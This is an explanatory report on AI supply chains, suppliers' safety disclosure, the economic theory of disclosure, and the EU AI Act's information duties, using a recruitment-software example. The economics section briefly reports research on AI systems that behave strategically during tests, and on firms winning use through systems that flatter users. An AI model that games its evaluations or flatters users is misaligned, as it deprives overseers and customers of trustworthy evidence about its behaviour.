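# What AI suppliers large and small disclose about safety and assurance, and how it reaches the companies that build on them

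## The AI supply chain and the documents that travel along it

An AI supply chain, or AI value chain, is the series of companies that supply the data, computing, models, products and services needed to bring an AI system to its user. Few companies build an entire AI product themselves. Most rent a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, such as a large language model, and build a narrower product on top of it. The product's users then depend on tests that other companies ran, sometimes companies they have no contract with. Disclosure means giving information about a system to the public, customers or regulators. Assurance is evidence from tests, audits or certification that a supplier's claims about the system are true. Suppliers differ widely in how much of each they provide, and some governments, above all the European Union, have begun to make some of it compulsory.

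The AI supply chain is long, and outsiders can see only some of it. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model developers, collected more than 13,000 news stories, press releases and company blogs, and used a language model to extract who supplies, funds or owns whom. The resulting map includes about 9,700 organisations. When they checked 50 of the recorded links by hand, 45 were right in every respect, one was wrong about whether a deal had gone through, and four had sources they could no longer check. The map is densest around the large developers, because the search began there, and it does not include private deals. Its coverage is probably worst for small firms that sell to a single profession.

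### One product and four companies

Suppose a company with 20 employees sells software that ranks job applicants to a bank's personnel department. The company hasn't trained its own model, so it rents a language model from a large developer through a cloud service. The software picks out each applicant's education and past jobs from the CV, compares them with the job description, gives a score and produces a shortlist. A recruiter at the bank makes the decision. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked through a design much like this one with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo, but in their version a bank can build the software as well as use it.

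The model developer and the cloud company are upstream suppliers, which means other companies build their models, data, tools or services into AI products. The 20-person company is the downstream provider, which builds a system on a model and offers it under its own name. It is also a specialised supplier, because it sells AI for one line of work. The bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. Chip makers and the firms that label training data are further upstream. The applicants are at the far end of the chain and have not bought or signed anything. The EU AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk, a category that covers systems in listed sensitive uses and safety components of regulated products. The Act places most of the duties for such a system on the downstream provider.

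One company can hold several of these roles. Cen and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which is a research laboratory, a supplier of models and the operator of a chatbot. A cloud company may host a developer's model and also sell a competing model of its own.

### What each company can see

The developer knows how it trained the model, on what data, and which tests the model failed. It probably does not know that anyone is using the model to rank applicants at a bank. The cloud company has contracts with both the developer and the 20-person company and runs the machines, but has little reason to read the CVs. The 20-person company knows its own software and test results but has not seen the training data. Schnurr (2026) notes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that a company in this position has a contract with the cloud service but perhaps none with the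 developer, and that it typically cannot access the logs recorded on the model's side.

Each company along the chain can add a system prompt, a standing text that the model reads before the user's input, but according to *Position is Power* (2025) each can see only the prompts it wrote itself. The bank sees scores and shortlists, knows the jobs, and in time learns how the people it hired performed, so it is in the best position to notice a problem. But it would struggle to find out whether the model, a prompt or the CV-reading step caused it.

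Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, gave this problem its usual name, the "accountability horizon", meaning the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows its direct partners and perhaps their partners, but little beyond that. This makes risk assessment especially difficult, because it requires knowing both how one company built the model and what another is using it for, and often no single company knows both. Cobbe and colleagues argue from how cloud services work and do not measure how often the problem occurs. Some of their details are also out of date. When they wrote, customers could reach OpenAI's commercial services only through Microsoft's cloud, but Cen and colleagues record OpenAI models on Google's cloud as well. This hardly weakens the argument, since more routes to the same model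 mean more possible intermediaries.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives confidentiality as the likely reason why knowledge of risks stays with the company that has it, but adds two causes that openness alone would not fix. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk, and some risks arise only when parts from different suppliers work together. For example, the CV-reading step might drop the dates from an unusual page layout, and the model might then treat the missing dates as years out of work. Each part could have passed its own tests, with no supplier hiding anything. IBM researchers made the general point in 2019 that a system built from safe components can be unsafe, and that one with unsafe components can sometimes be safe. Even if every supplier documented its component honestly, someone would still have to test the finished product.

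Some links also form and end while the software runs. If the ranking product looked up an applicant's former employer through an online search service, that service would briefly become part of a high-risk system. Schnurr points out that the service's operator might never learn of this.

### The documents and who checks them

Most of the voluntary documents go back to a handful of proposals from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets, modelled on the sheets that electronics makers issue with their components. In *FactSheets*, the IBM team of Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2019; first version posted in 2018) borrowed the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a supplier states in writing, with evidence, that its product meets a standard. Shortly after that first version, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*,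 a record of one or two pages to accompany a trained model. The record would state what the model is and is not for, and how well it performs for different groups of people, for instance by age, sex and skin type.

Mitchell and colleagues filled in two sample cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. Each model has a single task, so its developers can state that task and test the model on it. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list every use in advance, and is unlikely to have tested it on ranking CVs for a bank. The original template was also lenient about training data, requiring only minimal information where details "may not be possible to provide in practice".

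A FactSheet describes the finished service rather than the model inside it. In the example, the large developer would write the model card and the 20-person company would write the FactSheet. Arnold and colleagues acknowledged that suppliers would run the tests themselves, which separates a declaration from a certification by an outside body. They wanted standard metrics and test conditions because a supplier that chooses its own may pick ones that make its service look good. They also thought that requiring outside checks before anyone knew what to check might stifle a young industry.

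The table lists the documents that might accompany the CV-ranking product. Technical documentation is the file on design and testing that a law requires a provider to keep. There are two such files here, one for the model and one for the product.

| Document | Who writes it | Who reads it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card or system card (a published account of a model or system, its tests and its limits) | The model developer | Anyone | Nobody as a matter of course; outside researchers can rerun some tests |
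| Training-data summary | The model developer | Anyone | The EU's AI Office oversees the duty to publish, without going through the data item by item |
| Technical documentation of the model | The model developer | Authorities; downstream providers get a shorter version | Authorities, if they ask for it |
| Technical documentation of the product | The 20-person company | Authorities | The company itself before sale; authorities afterwards, if they ask |
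| Instructions for use | The 20-person company | The bank | The company itself, then the bank in daily use |
| Audit report | An outside auditor, often at the supplier's expense | Whoever the supplier shows it to | The auditor checks the supplier; a second check on the auditor is rare |
| Certificate | A certification body | Customers and the public | The certification body, which may itself answer to an accreditation body |
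| Contract warranty (a promise that gives the customer a claim if it proves false) | The supplier's lawyers, or both sides' in a large deal | The customer | Usually nobody, until there is a dispute |

The last column shows little outside checking. Most of these documents are first checked by the company that wrote them, and outsiders check them only if a regulator asks, a researcher takes an interest or someone sues. Certificates and audits are the exception, but a certificate gives the result without the evidence behind it, so a reader has to know what the standard covers.

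Cobbe and colleagues describe cloud suppliers that offer smaller customers non-negotiable standard terms and disclaim responsibility for the consequences of using the service. But a bank can insist on warranties from a company of 20 people, which may then end up vouching for a model about which its own supplier has promised it very little.

Suppliers' documents also become part of other companies' documents. Punzi and colleagues turned the EU's requirements for recruitment systems into a checklist of 94 items with 488 questions, which they have yet to try out on real projects. One question is whether the provider can see the whole computation, including the parts that other companies' components carry out, and the evidence the researchers suggest includes the language model developer's model card. A page that the developer wrote for the general public then becomes part of the legal file on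 a product the developer may not know about. The provider can add analyses of the model's inner workings if the model is open, but with a closed model it can only test the outputs and otherwise rely on what the developer chose to release.

Cobbe and colleagues doubt that model cards and datasheets help much here, because each describes one stage of the work and the missing information concerns the links between companies. The original model card template supports their view, since it has entries for the model's developer, version and licence but none for the host or anyone else who might add a prompt. Cards can also go out of date, because each describes one version and developers update their models regularly. A small customer may lack the means to retest the model after an update.

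### The public, the customer and the regulator

A supplier can disclose different information to different audiences. Schnurr proposes sorting it by sensitivity. A supplier would publish a component's purpose and main functions, give performance figures and test procedures to customers under a confidentiality agreement, and show its internal procedures, data sources and security weaknesses only to an authority or a trusted third party. Schnurr's paper was published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. Microsoft sells access to models through its cloud, so it has a stake in which information goes to which audience, although the proposed sorting is sensible enough.

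EU law already treats the audiences differently. Punzi and colleagues describe the information a model developer must give downstream providers as a strict subset of the file it keeps for the authorities. That file also describes the training methods in detail and gives the reasons for the main design choices. The 20-person company therefore has less information than the regulator when it has to show that its product meets the law.

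The opposite is just as possible. The 20-person company might publish nothing about safety on its website but give the bank a full set of test results under a confidentiality agreement. Anyone counting public documents would record that the company disclosed nothing. The large developer might publish a long and candid system card that doesn't report how the model scores CVs written in Italian, the one thing the bank cares about. Applicants are worse off than either company, since most of what they learn about the system comes through the bank.

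### Size and place in the chain

A company's size doesn't determine its position in the AI supply chain, though people often speak of "large developers" and "small deployers". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, describes how companies could be classified by staff or revenue, by the computing used to train a model, by what the model can do, or by how many people it affects. The same company can count as large on one measure and small on another. According to the report, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may be relatively small by head count, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small firm can build a hugely influential model. A rule based on staff numbers could miss such firms and cover a huge manufacturer that is only trying AI out. Legislators use more than one of these measures. Staff and finances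 determine which companies get lighter duties in the EU, and training compute helps identify the most powerful models.

Companies that sell AI products can be enormous. Microsoft, which built its Copilot assistant on OpenAI's models, has many times OpenAI's staff. IBM, according to the map by Cen and colleagues, rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. In both cases the larger company is downstream. The CV-ranking firm has few staff, little revenue and no training compute, but it could score tens of thousands of applicants a year if a few large banks bought its product.

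The roles would stay the same if a multinational software house sold the ranking product and a 50-person laboratory had trained the model. The information available to each would hardly change either, though the software house could bargain for more. So when specialised firms publish less than model developers, the reason may be their size, their place in the chain, or that their customers ask for information privately. To separate these explanations, we would need to compare large and small companies that do the same job.

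## Economic theory on which suppliers disclose

Since around 1980, economists have modelled when a seller who knows a product's faults will tell buyers about them. The first models predicted that nearly every seller would, even if no law required it. AI suppliers don't all do this, and later models show why by dropping one or another of the original assumptions. "Quality" in these models means anything buyers would pay more for, which can include safety.

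### The unravelling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and buyers can't see inside. The seller may keep quiet or be vague, but may not lie. If the box has no label, a sensible buyer assumes it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". By the same reasoning, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six. The seller gains nothing by being vague, and so gives the exact number.

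Suppose that AI suppliers' quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100 and that buyers pay one unit of money per point of expected quality. If every supplier is silent, buyers pay each one the average, 50. A supplier with a quality of 80 would gain 30 by publishing its test results, and every other supplier above 50 would also gain, so they all publish. The remaining silent suppliers average 25. Those above 25 then publish, the average falls to 12.5, and so on until only the worst are silent. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers who foresee it assume from the start that a silent supplier has the lowest quality.

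Grossman chose conditions that favour concealment, with a single seller and customers who will never come back, but the seller still gained nothing by concealing. Grossman wanted to know whether a law that compels disclosure adds anything to a law against lying, and in this model it does not.

### Which assumptions fail for AI

The argument assumes that disclosure costs nothing and that buyers can check it. It also assumes that suppliers know their own quality and that buyers know suppliers have this knowledge. Finally, buyers must notice when a supplier is silent, assume the worst, and agree on what good quality is. All of these assumptions are doubtful for AI, some more than others.

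The assumption that buyers can check what suppliers disclose is probably the weakest. A buyer can count apples or confirm that a supplier holds a certificate, but can't easily tell whether a model developer has published every test it ran. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result as Grossman with a salesman who can hide some of his data but not falsify any. Milgrom pointed out that buyers in the model must be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". In a second version, buyers can take in only a few results, and the salesman shows the best ones. Buyers can infer that the hidden results are no better than the worst one shown, but not how bad they are. A developer that ran 50 safety tests and published only the best ten would leave its customers in that position, and the worst result may be the one that matters for safety.

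The published results may also be wrong even if no one lied. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) argues that testers must allow for an AI system that behaves strategically during the test, and calls for using game theory to examine when test results really support a safety claim. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), AI firms may also win more use through cues of trustworthiness and systems that flatter the user than through information that users can verify.

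Many suppliers don't know their own quality either. The 20-person company in the CV-ranking example may never have tested its product on applicants with unusual careers. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes how a supplier with bad results stays silent when buyers can't tell it apart from one with inconclusive results. Many bad products can go undetected this way. Suppose disclosure is free but only half of the suppliers have test results. Buyers who reason correctly then value a silent supplier at about 41 out of 100, so every tested supplier that scores below 41 hides its results.

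Buyers may not be suspicious enough to make suppliers disclose. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a single seller, some of whose customers have never thought of a possible defect, and finds that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of such customers grows. A bank that has never considered that a CV-reading step might drop dates won't ask about it or think worse of a supplier that doesn't mention it.

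In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how people choose among AI systems of uneven quality. Over ten rounds of each of three tasks, participants could do the work themselves or delegate it to one of ten systems. Showing them each system's accuracy, but not the quality of its data, helped them avoid bad systems enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad ones. When shown both accuracy and data quality, they still delegated only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost around 20% compared with delegating everything. So even full information may earn a good supplier less than the theory predicts. Because the experimenters decided what buyers saw, the study can't show whether buyers punish a supplier that chooses not to disclose.

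The apple example is also simple because every buyer prefers more apples. *Private disclosure* (de Meza, 1984) showed that sellers may reveal too little when buyers rank products differently. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) found that when products have several attributes and buyers have different tastes, both good and bad firms may stay silent even if disclosure is free. AI products fit this description. A model that refuses most questions about violence might suit a school but be useless to a criminal defence lawyer, so publishing its refusal rate would attract the school and put off the lawyer.

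Another difficulty, which the apple seller doesn't face, is that the people at risk may not be the buyers. If the ranking software treats older applicants unfairly, the applicants bear most of the harm. The bank will pay extra for evidence of fairness only to the extent that it fears lawsuits, bad publicity or bad hires. Because unravelling works through the price, it leads suppliers to disclose only what their paying customers care about.

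Grossman proposed a substitute for when checking quality costs too much, which is a warranty against a failure that both sides can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers then don't need to know the quality, because the seller pays if the product fails. A warranty would work reasonably well for software that crashes, but badly for software that wrongly ranks a good applicant low, because the bank never finds out how that person would have done in the job. Grossman also assumes that the customer can't affect the chance of failure, but the bank decides how much weight its recruiters give the scores. And a supplier with 20 people might not have the money to pay out.

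### When disclosure costs something

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Robert Verrecchia, in a 1983 paper on company managers, added a cost of disclosure. Unravelling now stops part of the way down. Take the same suppliers, with quality ranging evenly from 0 to 100, and let disclosure cost c for each customer, in the same units as quality. Call the cut-off quality t, so that suppliers above t disclose and those below it don't. Buyers value silent suppliers at their average, which is t/2. A supplier exactly at the cut-off earns the same either way:

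t − c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

If c is 10, the cut-off is 20 and 80% of suppliers disclose. If c is 40, the cut-off is 80 and only 20% do. Once c reaches 50, nobody does. A higher cost also makes silence harder to interpret. When c is 40, the silent suppliers have an average quality of 40, but some are close to 80, so a buyer who refuses to deal with any of them turns away a lot of decent products.

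Jovanovic concluded that the market produces too much disclosure and found no support for making it compulsory. In the example, at a cost of 10, four in five suppliers pay to distinguish themselves from the rest. This spending averages 8 per customer across the whole market and doesn't improve any product. Jovanovic urged caution about these conclusions, mainly because sellers in the model cannot lie about their products. We can also infer little from them about a market where disclosure would lead buyers to use a system differently or push a supplier to fix it.

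The cost of disclosure may be the harm from competitors using the information, rather than an auditor's bill. According to Christina Zhu's lecture slides on Verrecchia's model, this kind of cost can fall over time, which lowers the cut-off for disclosure. That might explain why companies report some things late. A model developer could likewise wait to describe its training methods until rivals have caught up.

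### Why size matters

An audit costs roughly the same whether the supplier has ten customers or a thousand, so the cost per customer falls as the number of customers grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit costs €60,000 and lets a supplier charge 2% more on each €20,000 contract. The supplier then earns an extra €400 per customer and recovers the cost at 150 customers. The revenue that earns the extra 2%, here €3 million, determines whether the audit pays for itself. Ten banks paying €300,000 each would provide the same revenue as 150 small clients, so a firm with very few staff could still find an audit worthwhile.

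Much of the audit might concern a base model that other suppliers also use. If that part costs €45,000 and 30 suppliers share it, each pays €1,500 for it plus €15,000 for the audit of its own product. The total is €16,500, and the break-even point drops to 42 customers. If only five suppliers share it, each pays €24,000 in total and breaks even at 60 customers, which still achieves most of the reduction.

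The cut-off model applies to these figures if one point of quality is worth €40 on each contract. An audit costing €400 per customer is then equivalent to 10 points of quality, as in the first case above. The table shows the share of suppliers that would disclose at each size, assuming that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 within every size group and that buyers know each supplier's size.

| Customers per supplier | Share that disclose, paying €60,000 each | Share that disclose, paying €16,500 each |
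|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0% | 72.5% |
| 50 | 40% | 83.5% |
| 150 | 80% | 94.5% |
| 600 | 95% | 98.6% |

Small suppliers in this table are as good as large ones, but a survey of published documents would make them look much worse. Disclosing nothing should count more heavily against a large supplier, because a supplier with 600 customers that discloses nothing must have a quality below 5, while one with 50 customers could have a quality as high as 60. Buyers who don't adjust for size will undervalue small firms.

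The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of size somewhat. A larger supplier often has a more complicated product, which takes longer to audit. Having more customers also doesn't reduce the loss per customer from helping competitors, and the largest developers may have the most to lose.

### Two companies and one safety level

All the models so far treat quality as fixed and ask only who will reveal it. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask instead how safe a product will be when two companies build it in turn. They extend *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), an earlier model of the same bargain without a regulator. Their players are a regulator, the developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts the model to one field. In the simplest version safety is a single number, and the game runs as follows:

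1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree on how to split the revenue.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses its safety level, b₀.
4. The specialist leaves the safety level as it is or raises it to b₁.
5. The product earns revenue in proportion to b₁, and the companies split it as agreed.

Either company can walk away, and then neither earns anything. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the developer's share of revenue is d and all the other constants are 1, the developer's profit is d × b₁ − b₀² and the specialist's is (1 − d) × b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)². Without regulation, the developer supplies b₀ = d/2 of safety and the specialist adds (1 − d)/2, so the product's total safety, b₁, is 0.5 however they split the revenue.

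The table applies these formulas to an equal split.

| Minimum safety level | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 for the developer only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

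The second row shows the backfiring in the paper's title. The developer knows that the law will force the specialist to raise safety to 0.49 regardless, so it stops spending on safety. The specialist does all the work, keeps almost no profit, and stops at the legal minimum, which is slightly below the level the two would have reached without the law. The loss can be larger, because with an equal revenue split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety to that minimum. Laufer and colleagues also worked through the 0.49 case with the companies choosing the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and does half of the safety work, but the product's safety is still only 0.49.

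They proved that every game of this type has some weak rule on the specialist that backfires, provided that both companies get some of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated safety level can't backfire, since the product must meet it. In a simulation with one developer and three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone reduced safety in two of the three fields.

The last row of the table shows the opposite effect. Rules on both companies double the final safety level, and both companies earn more than they did without rules. They couldn't have achieved this by promising each other to do more, because once the developer has spent its money, the specialist earns more by cutting back unless the law holds it to its promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some firms openly call for regulation. A rule on the developer alone also improves safety in the example,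 but the developer earns less than it did without rules.

Tsoy (2026) replied directly to this model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* and found no backfiring. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies several competing firms, which bear the cost of accidents and pay the developer a fee. A minimum standard for those firms changes nothing if it is below what they would do anyway. A higher standard makes the product safer and never causes the developer to invest less. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

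Two differences between the models seem especially important. Tsoy's firms do any safety work the developer leaves undone, up to the level that suits them, whereas the specialist in the unregulated game adds the same amount however much the developer does. Tsoy's developer also negotiates its fee after investing, so it can charge customers for the work it has saved them. In the earlier model, the companies have already fixed the split by then, and once a legal minimum binds, extra work by the developer only saves the specialist money. Whether weak rules backfire in practice may therefore depend on details such as how often suppliers renegotiate their contracts.

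Tsoy finds that, left to the market, the developer may still invest too little in safety, because it collects only part of the benefit its customers receive. Its return on safety work grows with the number of customers, though, since one improvement to the model helps all of them. The competing firms tend to invest more than would maximise the industry's profit, but stiffer competition can leave them with less money to invest. Very strict rules may drive the developer out of the market or make firms give up the model. Tsoy assumes that the firms are alike and that regulators enforce rules perfectly, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

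Another extension, *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026), models one developer and two competing customers, but it covers prices and computing subsidies rather than safety. It finds that policies promoting competition on quality always benefit consumers, while the benefit of promoting price competition depends on costs. However, firms can hardly compete on safety unless buyers can see how safe their products are.

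### Predictions and limits

If these models are roughly right, revenue and the number of customers should predict disclosure better than the number of staff. For example, a small laboratory whose model thousands of companies use has much more reason to disclose than a large engineering firm that sells one AI product to five clients.

The number of clients a supplier has should also affect who receives the information. If answering one client's safety questions costs €1,000 and preparing a public report costs €20,000, a supplier with fewer than 20 clients saves money by answering each one privately. Specialised suppliers with few clients might therefore publish little even when those clients are well informed.

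In theory, suppliers are most willing to disclose what outsiders can check cheaply, such as a certificate or a score on a public test. Claims about how a product behaves when one bank uses it to recruit staff are harder to verify and bring in less extra revenue. Better methods of checking and cheaper audits could therefore increase disclosure without any new duty to disclose.

None of the models provides the actual numbers. The 2% premium is invented, and the whole size example depends on it. If buyers pay nothing extra for an audited product, the audit is not worthwhile however many customers the supplier has. Theory alone also does not explain why a particular supplier is silent. The supplier may have bad results or no results, it may find disclosure too expensive, or its customers may not care or may have received answers privately. Asking suppliers for their reasons can help separate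 these cases, although a supplier with bad results has an obvious motive to blame the cost.

Neither group of models can show whether a supplier would make its product safer if it had to publish its test results. Grossman's and Milgrom's models and the cut-off model take quality as given, so disclosure can't improve it. In the model by Laufer and colleagues, companies choose how safe to make the product, but they have nothing to hide because revenue depends on the true level of safety.

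## Legal analysis of what suppliers must tell the next company

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, makes part of this disclosure a legal duty. A model developer must give information to the companies that build on its model, those companies must give information to their customers, and each answers to the authorities for its own part. This causes a problem for companies in the middle, such as the 20-person company in the recruitment example. It must show that its product meets the law, but the developer holds some of the evidence and owes the company much less information than it owes the regulator.

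### What the model developer owes

Article 53 of the Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep two sets of documents. One is a technical file, which the AI Office (the European Commission's department for AI) and national authorities can ask to see. The other is for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. Annex XII lists the minimum these companies must receive. The developer has to describe the tasks the model is meant to perform, the acceptable use policy, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, and the tools needed for integration. It also has to state the type and origin of the data used for training, testing and validation, and explain how it curated that data.

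None of these items is a test result. The list entitles the 20-person company to know how many parameters the model has, but not how often it gets things wrong or whether it treats men and women alike. Under Article 53, the authorities' file does include the results of the developer's evaluations. Annex XI adds the training methods, the reasons for the main design choices, the computing and energy used and, where applicable, the methods for detecting bias in the data. Punzi and colleagues describe the downstream list as a strict subset of this file, which is very nearly right, because only a few practical details, such as which software versions to use with the model, appear in Annex XII alone.

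The list is a minimum, however. Article 53 also requires the documents to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to comply with the Act. Recital 101, in the Act's preamble, explains that downstream providers need this understanding both to integrate the model and to meet their own obligations. On a generous reading, the 20-person company can therefore demand any test result it needs to meet the requirements for recruitment software. But the same provision protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, and a cautious developer will read the duty to disclose narrowly. The Act doesn't specify how far this protection may limit the "good understanding" that downstream providers are owed.

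Developers of open models need not produce either set of documents if they let anyone use, change and pass on the models and publish their weights, architecture and usage information. This exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classifies as posing systemic risk.

### The Code of Practice and its form

In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that developers can sign to show how they comply. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to drawing up documentation for each model, keeping it up to date and giving the relevant parts to downstream providers. The chapter includes a Model Documentation Form. Each entry has boxes showing whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers, so a developer can fill in one form and give each audience a different extract.

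The code adds a deadline, which Article 53 lacks. Signatories must publish contact details for requests. If a downstream provider needs information beyond what the form contains to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer should supply it within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances. This is probably the most useful part of the chapter for a small company, because it covers information the form omits. The same protection for trade secrets applies, though, so a developer can meet the deadline by refusing the request on those grounds.

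Punzi and colleagues conclude that the code leaves most of the information gap open, because its form mostly follows the two annexes. The code is also voluntary. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance, which Punzi and colleagues think gives the developer broad discretion over what to share. When the code opened for signature in 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Article 53 still binds both companies, but neither made the 14-day commitment.

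According to the European Commission's text, a national authority can obtain items from the form through the AI Office if they are strictly necessary for its work, in particular for checking a high-risk system whose provider did not make the underlying model. Anyone who receives the information must keep it confidential. A regulator examining the CV-ranking product could therefore get the developer's evaluation results, find that they bear on the product's compliance, and be unable to show them to the company it is examining.

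### Written agreements between suppliers

Article 25(4) covers what goes into a particular high-risk product, including tools, services, components and processes as well as models, whereas Article 53 covers the model in general. The supplier of any of these and the provider of the high-risk system must agree in writing what information, capabilities, technical access and other help the provider will receive. Schnurr explains that the help has to be enough for the provider to comply, judged by the generally acknowledged state of the art. The parties can negotiate how they cooperate, but they can't waive the duty if the article applies to the supplier.

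Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source parts from its requirement for a written agreement, unless they are general-purpose models. If the step that reads the CVs is an open-source program that drops dates from unusual layouts, its developers owe the 20-person company nothing. Oddly, developers of open general-purpose models still need the written agreements, even though they don't have to provide the documents required by Article 53 unless the model poses systemic risk. It's hard to see how a developer could sign an agreement with every company that downloads its model, since many of those companies will never contact it.

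Another rule, Article 25(2), deals with systems that become high-risk after their sale. Suppose that instead of buying the ranking product, the bank told a general office chatbot to rank applicants. That would change the chatbot's intended purpose and make the bank the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties. The chatbot's original provider would have to cooperate closely, hand over the necessary information and give whatever technical access the bank could reasonably expect. The original provider can avoid these obligations by clearly specifying that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system.

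### Instructions for the deployer

The 20-person company must give the bank instructions for use. Under Article 13, these must include the product's intended purpose, its accuracy and how the company measured it, the known circumstances in which it may create risks, the arrangements for human oversight, and how to collect and read its logs. The instructions must also report performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". A rejected applicant can ask the bank to explain the software's role and the main elements of the decision.

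| Who gives the information | Who receives it | What the recipient gets | Where the duty is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design and training methods, reasons for the main choices, data sources, computing and energy used, evaluation results | Article 53(1)(a) and Annex XI |
| Model developer | Downstream provider | Intended tasks, use policy, architecture, input and output formats, licence, integration tools, type and origin of data | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII |
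| Supplier of a model, tool, service or other part | Provider of the high-risk system | The information, access and help set out in their written agreement | Article 25(4) |
| Original provider of a system that was not high-risk | Company that turns it into a high-risk system | Necessary information, reasonably expected access and help, unless the original provider ruled out the change | Article 25(2) |
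| Provider of the high-risk system | Deployer | Instructions for use, with accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and, when appropriate, results for specific groups | Article 13 |
| Deployer | Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, on request | Article 86 |

Only some of these duties apply yet. Article 53 has applied since August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market into line. The 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules, which include Articles 13 and 25. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the change to 27 July 2026, six days before those rules would have started to apply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list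 of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The amendments also gave slightly larger firms some relief that had been limited to small ones.

For now, the 20-person company can ask the developer for the Annex XII documents, but the Act doesn't yet give it a right to a written agreement. The bank doesn't yet have a right under the Act to instructions for use. Both will need the information well before December 2027, because a company can't assemble a file on design and testing in the last few weeks. Schnurr reports that downstream companies are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the high-risk duties.

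### Was the system tested for bias?

Suppose the bank asks whether anyone has tested the product for bias between groups of applicants, such as men and women or older and younger people. The 20-person company can do much of this testing itself. Punzi and colleagues suggest submitting made-up applicant profiles that differ in one respect, comparing scores across demographic and language groups, and removing items from a CV to see how the score changes. These tests all work with a closed model. For example, the company could submit 1,000 CVs twice, once under men's names and once under women's. If the men's versions made the shortlist 230 times and the women's 180 times, it would have found a gap of five percentage points without seeing any training data.

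The company would not know why the gap exists. It could test its own prompt and CV-reading step separately, but only the developer knows whether it had noticed a similar pattern in the model and tried to correct it. If the company took its test CVs from the internet, it also can't rule out that they were in the training data. The result holds only for the model version it tested. Punzi and colleagues point out that an update to a third-party model can introduce inconsistent or unfair scores, so the company needs to know when the model changes and rerun its tests.

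So the company turns to the developer. The Annex XII documents describe the type and origin of the data, but they don't have to report bias tests. If the developer has signed the code, the company can ask for more and expect a reply within 14 days. The developer might send useful results, or refuse because the details are confidential. It might also reply that it has tested the model for stereotypes in general questions and answers but never on ranking CVs in Italian. In that case there are no relevant results to share, and Article 53 doesn't oblige the developer to test for every use its customers think of.

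Article 25(4) gives rights only to the provider of a high-risk system, so the developer can't use it to demand information from firms further up the chain, such as those that sold or labelled its training data. Whatever the developer knows about those firms comes from its own contracts.

The answer also loses detail on its way down to the bank and the applicant. The 20-person company's instructions to the bank must include results for particular groups when this is "appropriate", which is hard to dispute for recruitment software. The company will have its own figures and perhaps a line or two from the developer. The bank can then tell a rejected applicant how the software contributed to the decision, but the applicant's right to an explanation doesn't cover the bias test.

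According to Punzi and colleagues, the downstream provider is legally responsible for the conformity assessment, the check that the product meets the Act's requirements, but depends for part of its evidence on information that the Act only partly guarantees. They say developers also have more know-how, testing resources and bargaining power than the companies that build on their models. Their paper is a legal analysis supported by work with a bank's staff, and it doesn't count how many companies asked for evidence and failed to get it. Six of the 15 authors work at Intesa Sanpaolo, which would gain from fuller disclosure if it built such products itself.

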